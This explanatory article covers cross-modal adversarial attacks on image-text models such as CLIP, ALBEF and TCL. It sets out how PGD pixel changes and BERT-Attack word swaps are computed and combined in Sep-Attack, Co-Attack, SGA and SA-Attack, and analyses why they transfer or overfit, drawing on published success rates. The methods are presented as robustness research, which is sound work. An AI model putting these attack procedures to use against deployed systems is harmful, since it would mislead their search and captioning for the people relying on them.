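# Overfitting in cross-modal adversarial attacks on image-text models

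## How image-text models are attacked and how transfer is measured

An image-text model is a neural network that scores how well a picture and text match. People use such models to search photographs by description, write captions and locate a described object in a scene. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the model produce a wrong output. In a cross-modal attack, the attacker changes both a picture and its caption, using the altered version of one to decide how to alter the other.

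Researchers build these attacks mostly to measure how robust models are. They compute the changes on a model whose internals they can inspect, then try the same changes on other models, where they are usually much less effective. One suspected cause is overfitting, in which the changes mostly exploit peculiarities of the first model rather than weaknesses the others share. A robustness test that relied on overfitted changes would understate how vulnerable the other models are.

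### Embeddings and the four standard models

An image-text model contains one encoder for pictures and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates in a shared space. The usual measure of how well a picture embedding u matches a text embedding v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

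The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Developers train the encoders on large collections of captioned pictures. Each step of this contrastive training moves a picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) divides image-text models into aligned and fused types. An aligned model only compares the image embedding with the text embedding. A fused model has an extra encoder that combines them into a joint embedding.

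Their aligned model was OpenAI's CLIP, in two versions with different image encoders. CLIP-ViT uses a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. CLIP-CNN uses a convolutional network, ResNet-101, which passes small filters across the picture. Their fused models were ALBEF (short for "align before fuse") and TCL (for "triple contrastive learning"). Both have the same architecture, with a 12-layer vision transformer for pictures, a 6-layer transformer for text and another 6-layer transformer to fuse the two. They differ only in training. ALBEF is trained to align the image and text embeddings before fusing them, while TCL's training adds contrastive objectives within each modality and between whole inputs and their parts. These four models remain the standard test set in late 2026. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language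 Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses them.

### Retrieval and the attack success rate

Most experiments use image-text retrieval, in which a model ranks a gallery of items by how well they match a query. In text retrieval (TR), the model ranks captions for a query image. In image retrieval (IR), it ranks images for a query text. CLIP ranks items only by the similarity between the image and text embeddings. ALBEF and TCL use that similarity to select a shortlist, then reorder it using a matching score from the mixing encoder.

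The most common test set is a subset of Flickr30K containing 1,000 photographs with five captions each. Many researchers also use 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions from MSCOCO, a similar collection.

*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate at R@k as the share of originally correct matches that no longer rank in the top k after the attack. Suppose a model is given ten photographs and ranks a correct caption first for eight of them. The other two are not counted because the model got them wrong before the attack. After the attack, five of the eight still have a correct caption in first place. The best correct caption falls to second place for two others and to fifteenth for the last. The success rate at R@1 is therefore three out of eight, or 37.5%.

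The same attack looks much weaker at R@10. If all ten photographs originally had a correct caption in the top ten, and only the one whose caption fell to fifteenth has lost it, the success rate is 10%. Published results show a similar drop. When Ren and colleagues generated adversarial examples on ALBEF with SGA, a widely used cross-modal attack, and tested them on CLIP-ViT, the success rate for text retrieval was 32.39% at R@1 and 8.64% at R@10. Most of the successes at R@1 therefore pushed the correct caption out of first place but left one in the top ten.

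Attack success rates also tend to be lower for text retrieval than for image retrieval. In Flickr30K, each caption has only one correct photograph, but each photograph has five correct captions, and an attack on text retrieval fails if any of them still ranks first.

### Changing the picture

To decide how to change each pixel in a picture, an attacker uses the gradient of a chosen loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how fast the loss would rise. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in that direction in a single step.

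The standard image attack in this field is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues. It replaces the single large step with many small ones:

x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′)) ]

Here x′ is the current altered picture, L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves any pixel outside the permitted range around its original value back to the edge of that range after each step. PGD usually starts from a random point inside that range. Without the random start, it is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM).

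In image classification, the loss measures error on the true label. Retrieval has no such label, so attackers work on the embeddings directly. Zhang and colleagues pushed the embedding of the altered picture away from that of the original. Many later attacks instead minimise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered picture and its caption. This is a form of cross-modal guidance, because the text determines how the pixels change.

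The perturbation budget, the most an attack may change each colour value, is normally 2/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255 before scaling, so each may shift by at most two levels, which is very hard to see. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SGA, uses ten steps of 0.5/255, and most later papers do the same. A colour value that starts at its original level and moves in the same direction each time reaches the limit after four steps, so the remaining six can only hold it there or move it back. Attacks on image classifiers commonly use a budget eight times as large, 16/255, as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does.

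### Changing the caption

Gradients are less useful for attacking text than images, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. The usual method comes from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which replaces words using BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context.

The attacker begins by finding an influential word. In the caption "a man rides a horse along the beach", for example, the attacker replaces each word in turn with a placeholder and measures how far the text embedding moves. If replacing "horse" moves it furthest, the attacker changes that word. BERT proposes substitutes that fit the sentence, perhaps "bike", "camel" or "wave"; Lu and colleagues use a list of ten words. The attacker tries each candidate and keeps the one that raises the loss most, which in a cross-modal attack is the one that makes the caption match the picture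 worst. The attacker is usually allowed to change one word per caption.

Even an attack limited to one word can change what a caption means. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier attacks limit how many words change but not what the new words mean. If "horse" becomes "bike", the caption no longer describes the photograph, and a model that ranks another photograph first has arguably made no mistake. Some of the measured success of text attacks may come from substitutions like this one, which would mislead any competent model.

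### Source models, target models and transferability

The attacker computes the changes using the internals of a source model, which many researchers call the surrogate. A target model is a different model on which the attacker tries the finished picture and caption. White-box success is the attack success rate on the source model, and black-box success is the rate on a target model. Transferability is how well an attack computed on the source works on targets.

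Researchers differ in how much access to the target model they allow before the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the attacker no access to the target's architecture, parameters, gradients or outputs. Success then depends on what the surrogate and target models have in common.

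Models often have enough in common for an attack on one to mislead another. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing this transfer in 2013. It illustrates the effect with two very simple classifiers that tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifiers learned from different sets of examples but ended up with similar weights, so similar changes mislead both.

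Lu and colleagues measured how far this holds for image-text models. The table gives some of their success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the source model. Text retrieval is before the slash and image retrieval is after it.

| Model attacked | Picture only (PGD) | Caption only (BERT-Attack) | Both, computed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (source) | 52.45 / 58.65 | 11.57 / 27.46 | 65.69 / 73.95 |
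| TCL | 3.06 / 6.79 | 12.64 / 28.07 | 17.60 / 32.95 |
| CLIP-ViT | 8.96 / 13.21 | 29.33 / 43.17 | 31.17 / 45.23 |
| CLIP-CNN | 10.34 / 14.65 | 32.69 / 46.11 | 32.82 / 45.49 |

The altered pictures lose nearly all their effect on other models, while the altered captions keep all of theirs and do more harm to both CLIP models than to the model the attacker used to choose them. On CLIP, changing both inputs is barely more effective than changing the caption alone. A single word swap achieves a black-box attack success rate of roughly 30% in text retrieval on a CLIP model, so only the excess over that figure can count as evidence that the picture's perturbation transferred.

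### Attack overfitting

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when its parameters fit the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In attack overfitting, the attacker fits the perturbation while the model's parameters stay fixed. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, compare the adversarial example to the parameters, the source model to the training data, and the target models to the test data. An attack computed on one source model is then like a classifier trained on a single example, and the natural remedies are the ones that help in training, such as better optimisers and more varied data.

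An attack overfits when further gains on the source model bring no gain, or a loss, on target models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give the classic demonstration in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, where they computed attacks on the image classifier Inception-v3 and tested them on the related Inception-v4. One-step FGSM succeeded on 64.6% of images on the source and 23.5% on the target. The iterative version reached 99.9% on the source but only 14.8% on the target. Wang and colleagues found the same reversal in their benchmark, with the classifiers ResNet-50 as the source and VGG-16 as the target. Moving from one step to ten raised source success from 49.2% to 99.6% and cut target success from 54.6% to 36.5%.

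Part of this drop may occur simply because the iterative attack produces a smaller perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, but in the iterative attack, a pixel whose gradient changes sign along the way can end up short of the limit. A cleaner comparison holds the number of steps and the budget fixed. Xie and colleagues did this when they added a simple form of input diversity to the iterative attack, randomly resizing and padding the picture at about half the steps. Source success stayed at 99.9%, while target success rose from 14.8% to 35.5%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each new step, raised target success on VGG-16 to 57.9% with source success at 99.9%. An attack that almost always succeeds on the source can therefore transfer well or badly, depending partly on how the attacker made the perturbation.

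### Overfitting and the plain transfer gap

Black-box success is almost always lower than white-box success. Much of this difference may be a transfer gap that exists because the source and target models differ, and that would remain even if the attacker avoided overfitting to the source.

A first-order approximation, of the kind Yu and colleagues appeal to, shows how. If δ is a small perturbation, the target's loss rises by roughly

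δ · ∇L(target)

and the attacker has chosen δ using the gradient of the source. Where the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is large and the attack transfers. Where they are close to perpendicular, it is near zero, and the perturbation does almost nothing to the target even after a single cautious step. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) accordingly explains transferability by two factors, how similar the models' gradients are and how smooth the source model is. Both can vary between models while the attack procedure stays the same.

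ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture and differ in training, yet in the table above the picture-only attack's success rate in text retrieval falls from 52.45% on ALBEF to 3.06% on TCL. This comparison doesn't show how much of the fall is due to overfitting, because it involves one attack at one level of fit. Resizing can also interfere with transfer, because it can blur a perturbation of two levels per pixel. Lu and colleagues had to shrink pictures altered on ALBEF or TCL to 224 by 224 pixels before testing them on CLIP, and enlarge pictures altered on CLIP to 384 by 384 for the reverse test.

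The gap depends on the direction of transfer as well as on how similar the two models are. When Shen and colleagues computed their attack on ALBEF, it had a 62.33% success rate in text retrieval on CLIP-ViT. When they computed it on CLIP-ViT, the rate was 32.01% on ALBEF and 83.52% on CLIP-CNN. They suggest that results may vary between pairs because of differences in architecture, training objectives and learned representations. Some of the asymmetry probably arises because some targets are easier to mislead than others, since changing a single word does far more damage to CLIP than to ALBEF.

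Evidence of overfitting therefore has to come from comparing attacks that use the same source model, target model and budget. In image-text work, the success rate on the source model is often too coarse to show which attack fits that model more closely. SGA already exceeds 96% at R@1 on all four source models, which leaves little room for a higher score. Researchers can instead measure the similarity between the altered image and altered caption on the source model, which can keep falling after the success rate levels off.

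Ren and colleagues ran such a comparison with ALBEF as the source and CLIP-ViT as the target. They computed SGA with and without its final stage, a second attack on the text. Including that stage fit the attack more closely to the source, lowering the average similarity on ALBEF from −0.083 to −0.093. On CLIP-ViT, success at R@1 fell from 35.71% to 32.39% in text retrieval and from 48.32% to 44.07% in image retrieval. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Lu and colleagues report a spread of only about 0.35 points for SGA's text retrieval success on the same pair of models, but the comparison covers only that pair. Ren and colleagues also report a milder version of this effect in preliminary trials, where more elaborate contrastive losses raised success on the source model but barely changed black-box success. They connect both observations to earlier findings that transfer improves in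 flat regions of the loss, where small further changes to the input make little difference, and that raising the source model's loss is not enough by itself to improve transfer.

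## How the altered image and the altered text steer each other

In Sep-Attack, the attacker changes the picture and the caption independently. In Co-Attack, the altered caption guides the changes to the picture. SGA adds a second attack on the caption, guided by the altered picture. This second attack could fit the source model more closely and yet transfer worse to other models.

In the formulas below, v is the clean image and t is the clean caption, v′ and t′ are their altered versions, and f_I and f_T are the source model's image and text encoders. Changes to pixels and words stay within the usual limits.

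### Sep-Attack: no guidance

Sep-Attack, short for separate unimodal attack, runs PGD on the picture and BERT-Attack on the caption. Zhang and colleagues give the two objectives as:

picture: maximise D( f_I(v′), f_I(v) )

caption: maximise ‖ f_T(t′) − f_T(t) ‖

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, applied here to embeddings. The attacker compares each altered input only with its own clean original, so neither the image nor the caption influences how the other is altered. At the clean image, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The attack therefore needs PGD's random start to move away from that point.

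In fused models, an attacker can also target the joint embedding m(v, t). The attacker can search for the word that moves m furthest while the image stays clean, or for the pixel changes that move m furthest while the caption stays clean. The attack on each input then depends on the other input, but only on its clean version.

Changes to the image and the text can work against each other if they are computed separately. Zhang and colleagues give an example from visual entailment, a task in which the model judges whether a picture supports a sentence. Altering the picture alone changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". When they also altered the sentence independently, the attack failed.

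In a fused model, the image change and the text change each shift the joint embedding, and the total shift is roughly the sum of the two. If each shift has length 1 and the angle between them is 150 degrees, the total has a length of only about 0.52, half of what either change achieves alone. In an aligned model, the attack can fail when both changes shift their embeddings in the same direction, because the picture and caption embeddings start close together and still match after the move.

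### Co-Attack: the caption guides the picture

Zhang and colleagues proposed Co-Attack (Collaborative Multimodal Adversarial Attack), which changes the caption first because a complicated objective is hard to optimise over whole words. It then keeps the altered caption fixed while changing the image.

For an aligned model, the caption step is the same as in Sep-Attack. (The paper cites its picture objective at this point, evidently by mistake.) The picture step is:

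maximise D( f_I(v′), f_I(v) ) + α · D( f_I(v′), f_T(t′) )

The term before the plus sign is Sep-Attack's image objective, and the term after it, weighted by α, pushes the image away from the altered caption. When α is 0, the formula reduces to Sep-Attack. Zhang and colleagues tested whole numbers from 0 to 5 and found that every positive value made the attack stronger on the source model, with similar results for each. They set α to 3.

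For a fused model, the attacker picks the word that moves the joint embedding furthest while the picture is still clean. The picture step is then:

maximise D( m(v′, t′), m(v, t′) ) + α · D( m(v′, t′), m(v, t) )

Both sides of the first term contain the altered caption, so that term measures only what the change to the picture adds. The term weighted by α measures how far both changes together move the pair from its clean state, so it favours pixel changes that push in the same direction as the new word. Zhang and colleagues checked this on SNLI-VE, a visual entailment dataset. The angle between the two shifts ranged from 0 to 180 degrees when they computed the changes separately, but was mostly below 90 with Co-Attack.

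Co-Attack alters the caption first, then uses the altered caption to guide changes to the picture. It never revises the caption afterward, so the choice of replacement word depends on the source model's encoders but not on any altered picture. One term in the picture step's objective always compares the altered picture with the clean original.

Published comparisons of Sep-Attack and Co-Attack do not always isolate the effect of guidance. In Lu and colleagues' main results with ALBEF as the source, Sep-Attack targets the separate embeddings, while Co-Attack targets the joint one. The two attacks therefore differ in which embeddings they target as well as in whether the caption guides the changes to the image.

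### SGA: caption, picture, then caption again

Lu and colleagues designed SGA to replace Co-Attack's single picture-caption pair with a set of captions and resized pictures, which they argue gives more varied guidance. They also added a third stage, and all three lower the cosine similarity between a picture and a caption on the source model.

In stage 1, the attacker alters each of the picture's captions, usually five, against the clean picture:

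t′ᵢ = argmax −cos( f_T(t′ᵢ), f_I(v) )

Here argmax means the permitted caption with the highest value, which is the one least similar to the picture. Sep-Attack searches for a word that moves the caption away from its original wording, while SGA searches for one that moves it away from the picture.

In stage 2, the attacker starts from the clean picture and pushes it away from all the altered captions at once:

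v′ = argmax −Σᵢ Σₛ cos( f_I(resize(v′, s)), f_T(t′ᵢ) )

The sum runs over the captions i and over five picture sizes s, from half to one and a half times the original, with a little random noise added to each resized copy. With five captions, each of the ten PGD steps lowers the sum of 25 similarities. The formula includes neither the clean captions nor the embedding of the clean picture.

In stage 3, the attacker chooses the final caption t″ against the altered picture:

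t″ = argmax −cos( f_T(t″), f_I(v′) )

As Ren and colleagues note, this search restarts from the clean caption. The attacker discards the stage 1 captions, which affect the result only through the image they were used to make.

Stage 3 has less freedom than the formula suggests. Standard BERT-Attack uses only the caption to choose the word to replace and its possible substitutes. Stages 1 and 3 both start from the clean caption, so they should normally arrive at the same word and the same candidates. Stage 3 can still rank those candidates differently, because the attacker ranks them against a different image.

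### The chain of dependence

The table shows what the attacker compares the changing input with at each step.

| Step | Clean reference | Altered reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack, picture | Picture | None |
| Sep-Attack, caption | Caption | None |
| Co-Attack, caption | Caption (also the picture in fused models) | None |
| Co-Attack, picture | Picture (also the caption in fused models) | Caption |
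| SGA stage 1, caption | Picture | None |
| SGA stage 2, picture | None | Captions from stage 1 |
| SGA stage 3, caption | None | Picture from stage 2 |

Every design depends on the source model, because the attacker uses that model's encoders at every step. In SGA, however, the dependence accumulates. The model's embeddings determine the words in stage 1. Those words and the model's gradients determine the pixel changes in stage 2, and the model's embedding of the changed image then determines the final words.

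In stage 1, the attacker uses the source model only to measure how well words fit the clean picture. The picture itself does not depend on that model, so a word that fits it badly there may well fit it badly in another model too. In stage 3, the attacker measures words against a picture that was perturbed to have a particular embedding in the source model. Another model may embed that picture quite differently, so a word that is far from it in the source model may not be far from it in the other.

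In *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) criticise SGA for fitting the caption only to the altered picture. They argue that this risks overfitting because the source model alone generates that picture, whereas the clean picture does not depend on the model. "Alone" can only refer to the perturbation, which is so small that nearly everything in the altered picture still comes from the photograph. But the perturbation moves the source model's embedding of the picture, and stage 3 works from the moved embedding.

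An attack with a longer chain does not necessarily transfer worse. Lu and colleagues found that SGA transferred better than Co-Attack in nearly all their tests, although Co-Attack keeps a clean reference at every step. They also found that a five-stage version of SGA, which alters the image and the captions once more, transferred slightly better from ALBEF to TCL than the three-stage version.

### A worked example with invented numbers

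These invented numbers show how stage 3 could replace a good word with a worse one. Suppose that each embedding in the source model has two coordinates. The first is a shared part, which other models also represent, and the second is a source-only part, which reflects a peculiarity of the source model. The clean picture is at (1, 0) and the altered picture is at (0.8, −0.6). The attacker has two candidate captions, A at (0.6, 0.8) and B at (0.3, −0.954). All four embeddings have length 1, up to rounding, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

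A's similarity to the clean picture is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60, and B's is 0.30, so the attacker picks B, which has the lower similarity. With the altered picture, A's similarity falls to 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.00. B's rises to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.954 × 0.6, or about 0.81, because its source-only part now points the same way as the picture's. The attacker therefore switches to A.

Now take a target model whose score depends only on the shared part, and let that score be the product of the first coordinates.

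| Caption | Source, clean picture | Source, altered picture | Target, clean picture | Target, altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

On the target, B matches the picture half as well as A does, whichever version of the picture the target receives. The attacker found B, the more damaging word, in stage 1 but replaced it in stage 3 with A, which appears much more effective on the source model. The final pair has a similarity of 0.00 on the source and 0.48 on the target, compared with 0.81 and 0.24 if the attacker had kept B.

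The result depends heavily on the example's assumption that one direction in the source model has no effect in the target. Suppose instead that the target gives the second coordinate a weight w, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the same effect as in the source. With the altered picture, A then scores 0.48 − 0.48w and B scores about 0.24 + 0.57w, so A becomes the better choice once w exceeds about 0.23. Stage 3 would therefore help against targets that give the coordinate even a quarter of the weight it has in the source, and would do harm only against targets that give it very little.

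If real models behave like this, stage 3 should reduce attack success more on targets that differ greatly from the source. The available results are consistent with that, though nobody designed them to test it. Ren and colleagues saw stage 3 reduce success on CLIP-ViT, while Lu and colleagues saw a small gain from extra stages on TCL, which is much closer to ALBEF.

The example also assumes that the altered picture looks almost clean to the target, with a shared part that falls only from 1 to 0.8. Lu and colleagues' tests of SGA with changes to the picture alone give some idea of how realistic this is. Pictures altered on ALBEF had an attack success rate in text retrieval of 90.82% on ALBEF itself, 10.92% on CLIP-ViT, 12.52% on CLIP-CNN and 21.18% on TCL. Both CLIP models still ranked a correct caption first for about nine photographs in ten. The assumption is therefore reasonable for them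 but weaker for TCL, where the perturbation has a larger effect.

The example also assumes that stage 2 moves the picture closer to B, even though B is the caption that stage 1 chose and stage 2 is supposed to push the picture away from it. With only one caption, the picture would move away from B, perhaps to (0.8, 0.6), where B scores −0.33 and A scores 0.96, and stage 3 would keep B. With five captions, the other four can outweigh B. If all four lie near A, pushing the picture away from the whole set moves it towards B. In SGA, a switch like the one in the example is therefore most likely for a caption whose altered version differs from those of the picture's other captions.

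Real embeddings show some sign of the same pattern. In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared SGA's adversarial examples before and after stage 3. The average cosine similarity to the original input rose from 0.43 to 0.49, and the average distance from it fell from 17.64 to 14.82. The last stage undid part of the earlier change, much as the switch from B to A brings the caption back towards the clean picture. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a drift in meaning caused by the second word replacement rather than to overfitting. The stage 3 objective includes neither the clean caption nor the clean picture, so it does not prevent this move back towards the original.

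### Other ways to order the steps

Later designs differ mainly in which picture the attacker uses to choose the final word. Gao and colleagues keep stage 3 but add the clean picture to it. Their attacker looks for the caption that does best on a weighted sum of three losses, measured against the clean picture, the final altered picture and the altered picture from the step before it. The weights add up to 1. In the worked example, the attacker would go back to B if the clean picture had enough weight.

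Like Ren and colleagues, Chen and colleagues stop after stage 2, so the final word is the one the attacker chose against the clean picture. Shen and colleagues also alter the caption against the clean picture before altering the picture. Their picture step restores a clean reference that SGA lacks, because it pushes the picture away from both the original and altered captions. It also pulls the picture towards altered captions of other photographs.

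Yu and colleagues instead tie the caption more closely to the altered picture. Their attacker decides at the start which word to replace, then chooses the substitute again after every picture update, based on the latest altered version. Each new caption then guides the next update. This makes the chain much longer than SGA's, but Yu and colleagues also try to remove the source-specific part of each picture update before it influences the word choice.

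The attacker can also start with the picture and still choose the words using the clean version. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) first alters the picture by pushing its features away from the original's at many layers of the source model. If that fails, it runs BERT-Attack on the text with the clean picture, to avoid unnecessary changes. If that fails too, it ranks the altered texts by how close they are in meaning to the original and uses them one at a time to guide further changes to the picture. After each attempt, the attacker checks whether the answer has changed on the target, which is a fine-tuned version of the source model. An SGA attacker gets no such feedback and must choose the last word using only the source model.

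## The view that the guidance is too uniform

One explanation for poor transfer is that the attacker uses too little variety when computing the changes. A photograph has many valid captions, but Co-Attack uses only one to decide how to change the pixels. Lu and colleagues argue that this makes the altered picture "highly correlated with the alignment pattern of the white-box model", meaning that the perturbation exploits the particular way the source model matches that picture to that caption. Their attack, SGA, tries to remedy this by using sets of captions and resized pictures.

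### Many captions for one picture

Suppose a photograph has the captions "a man rides a horse along the beach" and "someone in a red shirt on horseback by the sea". An attacker who pushes the picture away from the first caption will usually push it somewhat away from the second too, because the source model places the captions close together, but the attacker's objective does not require this. Another model may arrange the captions differently, so that the altered picture is still near the second. If that caption ranks first in text retrieval, the attack fails.

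Lu and colleagues measured how often this happens to pictures altered on ALBEF. They took the pictures that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, then counted how many matched at least one of their captions on a target model, excluding the caption paired with the picture during the attack.

| Attack | Matched no caption on ALBEF | Of these, matched another caption on TCL | On CLIP-ViT | On CLIP-CNN |
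|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 74.60% | 46.78% | 41.69% | 41.82% |
| Co-Attack | 80.60% | 50.50% | 40.82% | 42.93% |
| SGA | 97.20% | 28.91% | 34.67% | 38.58% |

Guidance from a single caption did not reduce these failures on TCL, where Co-Attack's failure rate was slightly higher than Sep-Attack's. SGA's rate was about 22 points lower than Co-Attack's on TCL, but only 6 points lower on CLIP-ViT and 4 on CLIP-CNN. The comparison may understate the improvement, because SGA's rates include many pictures on which the older attacks failed even on ALBEF.

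The older attacks also affect a picture's captions unevenly on ALBEF, the source model. After Co-Attack, the most affected caption ranked around 2,400th in the gallery, while the least affected ranked around 600th. A caption that still ranks relatively high on the source model seems more likely to return to the top on another model.

However, the altered pictures often also failed against the caption used in the attack. Of the pictures that Co-Attack separated from that caption on ALBEF, only 40.51% remained separated from it on TCL, so neglect of the other captions cannot fully explain the failures. (A picture can match several captions, so these failures overlap with those in the table.) SGA raised this share to 54.38%, which suggests that its variety does more than cover the captions Co-Attack ignores. But SGA also uses a different loss, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

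The argument also assumes that perturbations that strongly affect the source model tend to strongly affect the target. Lu and colleagues support this by noting that 40.51% is far above Co-Attack's overall success rate of 15.21% on TCL. But the overall rate counts only attacks that defeat all the captions, while the 40.51% concerns just one caption. The assumption also conflicts with the idea of attack overfitting. The many-captions argument needs only a weaker assumption, that pushing the picture away from more captions helps even if pushing it further from the same caption does not.

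### SGA's caption sets and picture sizes

SGA adds only captions and resized images that should still match. The captions all belong to the same photograph in the dataset, and image models tend to produce similar outputs when a picture changes size. The random noise in each resized copy has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 colour levels. This is over six times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel, so a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values should do poorly.

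Lu and colleagues tested both kinds of variety by varying the number of image sizes and captions, with ALBEF as the source model and TCL as the target. The table gives attack success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K.

| Picture sizes | Captions | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 34.04% | 44.12% |
| 3 | 5 | 44.57% | 54.55% |
| 5 | 5 | 45.94% | 55.21% |
| 7 | 5 | 44.15% | 55.10% |
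| 5 | 1 | 40.04% | 51.14% |
| 5 | 2 | 45.52% | 54.69% |

Using one image size instead of five lowers SGA's attack success rate in text retrieval by about 12 points, while using one caption instead of five lowers it by about 6. Varying the image size helps roughly twice as much as varying the caption, although the argument for SGA starts from captions. Even with a single caption, SGA reaches 40.04% on TCL, compared with Co-Attack's 15.21%, so most of its lead must come from something other than the caption set.

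The gains also level off quickly. Going from two captions to five adds 0.42 points in text retrieval, less than the spread of 0.60 that Lu and colleagues report for SGA on this pair of models. Adding copies of the picture at 0.25 and 1.75 times its size lowers the rate slightly. This may be because shrinking a picture to a quarter of its size blurs away much of the small perturbation, so that copy gives the attacker little useful guidance.

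### SA-Attack's edited captions and block-wise transformations

*SA-Attack* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2023) argues that SGA still uses too little variety, because it varies pictures only by size and does not reword captions. It keeps SGA's three stages but adds edited captions to the picture step and transformed pictures to the final caption step.

The attacker edits a caption by replacing words with synonyms, or by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. "A man rides a horse along the beach" might become "a man rides a horse along the shore" or "a man rides horse along the beach". The attacker makes four edited copies of the clean caption and four of the caption altered in stage 1, then pushes the picture away from all eight copies and the clean caption. With the picture at five sizes, there are 45 similarities to lower for each caption.

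For the final caption step, the attacker divides the picture into blocks and applies a randomly chosen operation to each, such as a shift, flip, rotation, change of scale or added noise. The attacker makes four such copies of the clean picture and four of the altered one, then looks for the word that most reduces the caption's match with these eight copies and the untransformed clean picture. The pixel changes are already finished by then, so the block transformations affect only the choice of word.

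With ALBEF as the source, SA-Attack raised the attack success rate for text retrieval at R@1 from SGA's 46.05% to 48.16% on TCL, from 32.88% to 35.34% on CLIP-ViT and from 36.40% to 37.93% on CLIP-CNN. The rate on ALBEF itself fell from 97.29% to 96.56%. Across pairs of models, the gain was largest from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, where the rate rose from 39.59% to 45.72%, and smallest from CLIP-CNN to TCL, where it rose from 14.01% to 14.12%.

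The improvement on CLIP-ViT is more substantial than it looks, because BERT-Attack alone reached 29.20% in the same tests. SGA beat that by 3.7 points and SA-Attack by 6.1.

More variety may not be the cause of SA-Attack's results, however, because the attack also restores clean references that SGA leaves out. It pushes the picture away from clean captions as well as altered ones, and five of the nine pictures it uses to choose the final word come from the clean photograph. Its last step also starts from the already altered caption, whereas SGA returns to the clean one. If the one-word limit applies to each step separately, some captions may end up with two changed words.

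Making more copies did not help. The table shows success in text retrieval at R@1 with ALBEF as the source, with the number of copies of the other kind fixed at four in each row.

| What varies | Target | 4 copies | 8 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed pictures | TCL | 48.16% | 47.84% | 46.47% |
| Transformed pictures | CLIP-ViT | 35.34% | 35.21% | 35.09% |
| Edited captions | TCL | 48.16% | 47.73% | 48.05% |
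| Edited captions | CLIP-ViT | 35.34% | 35.09% | 35.09% |

He and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the attacker need not spend time choosing the number of copies. But it is also evidence against the simplest version of the uniformity view, that more variety always brings more transfer. The comparison starts at four copies, so the first few may still matter.

### Why the kind of variety may matter more than the amount

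Extra copies can either correct a bad choice or leave it unchanged, as the earlier example with invented numbers shows. The second coordinate of each point is the source-only part. With the altered picture at (0.8, −0.6), the attacker chose caption A, at (0.6, 0.8), over the more damaging caption B, at (0.3, −0.954).

Now suppose the attacker averages over two versions of the altered picture, at (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). A's similarities are 0.00 and 0.96, which average 0.48. B's are 0.81 and −0.33, which average 0.24. The source-only parts cancel, so the attacker chooses B again.

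If all the copies are at (0.8, −0.6), nothing cancels, however many there are. In general, if m is the average source-only part of the copies, the average similarities are:

A: 0.48 + 0.8m

B: 0.24 − 0.954m

The attacker chooses B once m rises above about −0.14.

| Copies of the altered picture | m | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at −0.6 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.81 | A |
| Ten at −0.6 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.81 | A |
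| Four at −0.6, one at 0.6 | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.58 | A |
| Three at −0.6, two at 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.35 | B |
| One at −0.6, one at 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.24 | B |

Two copies of the right kind can restore B when ten identical copies cannot. Real copies would fall between these extremes. Suppose each copy's source-only part is the sum of a value b, shared by all copies, and a random part that varies between them. Averaging n copies divides the spread of the random part by √n but leaves b unchanged. If b is −0.5 and the random part has a spread of 0.2, the average has a spread of 0.10 around −0.5 with four copies and about 0.06 with twelve. The attacker almost always picks A in both cases. A transformation that brought b close to zero would usually restore B with only four copies.

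This could explain why SA-Attack gained nothing from using more than four copies. The reason may be simpler for the transformed pictures. They only help the attacker choose from a short list of words, so more copies cannot improve the choice once the best word is clear.

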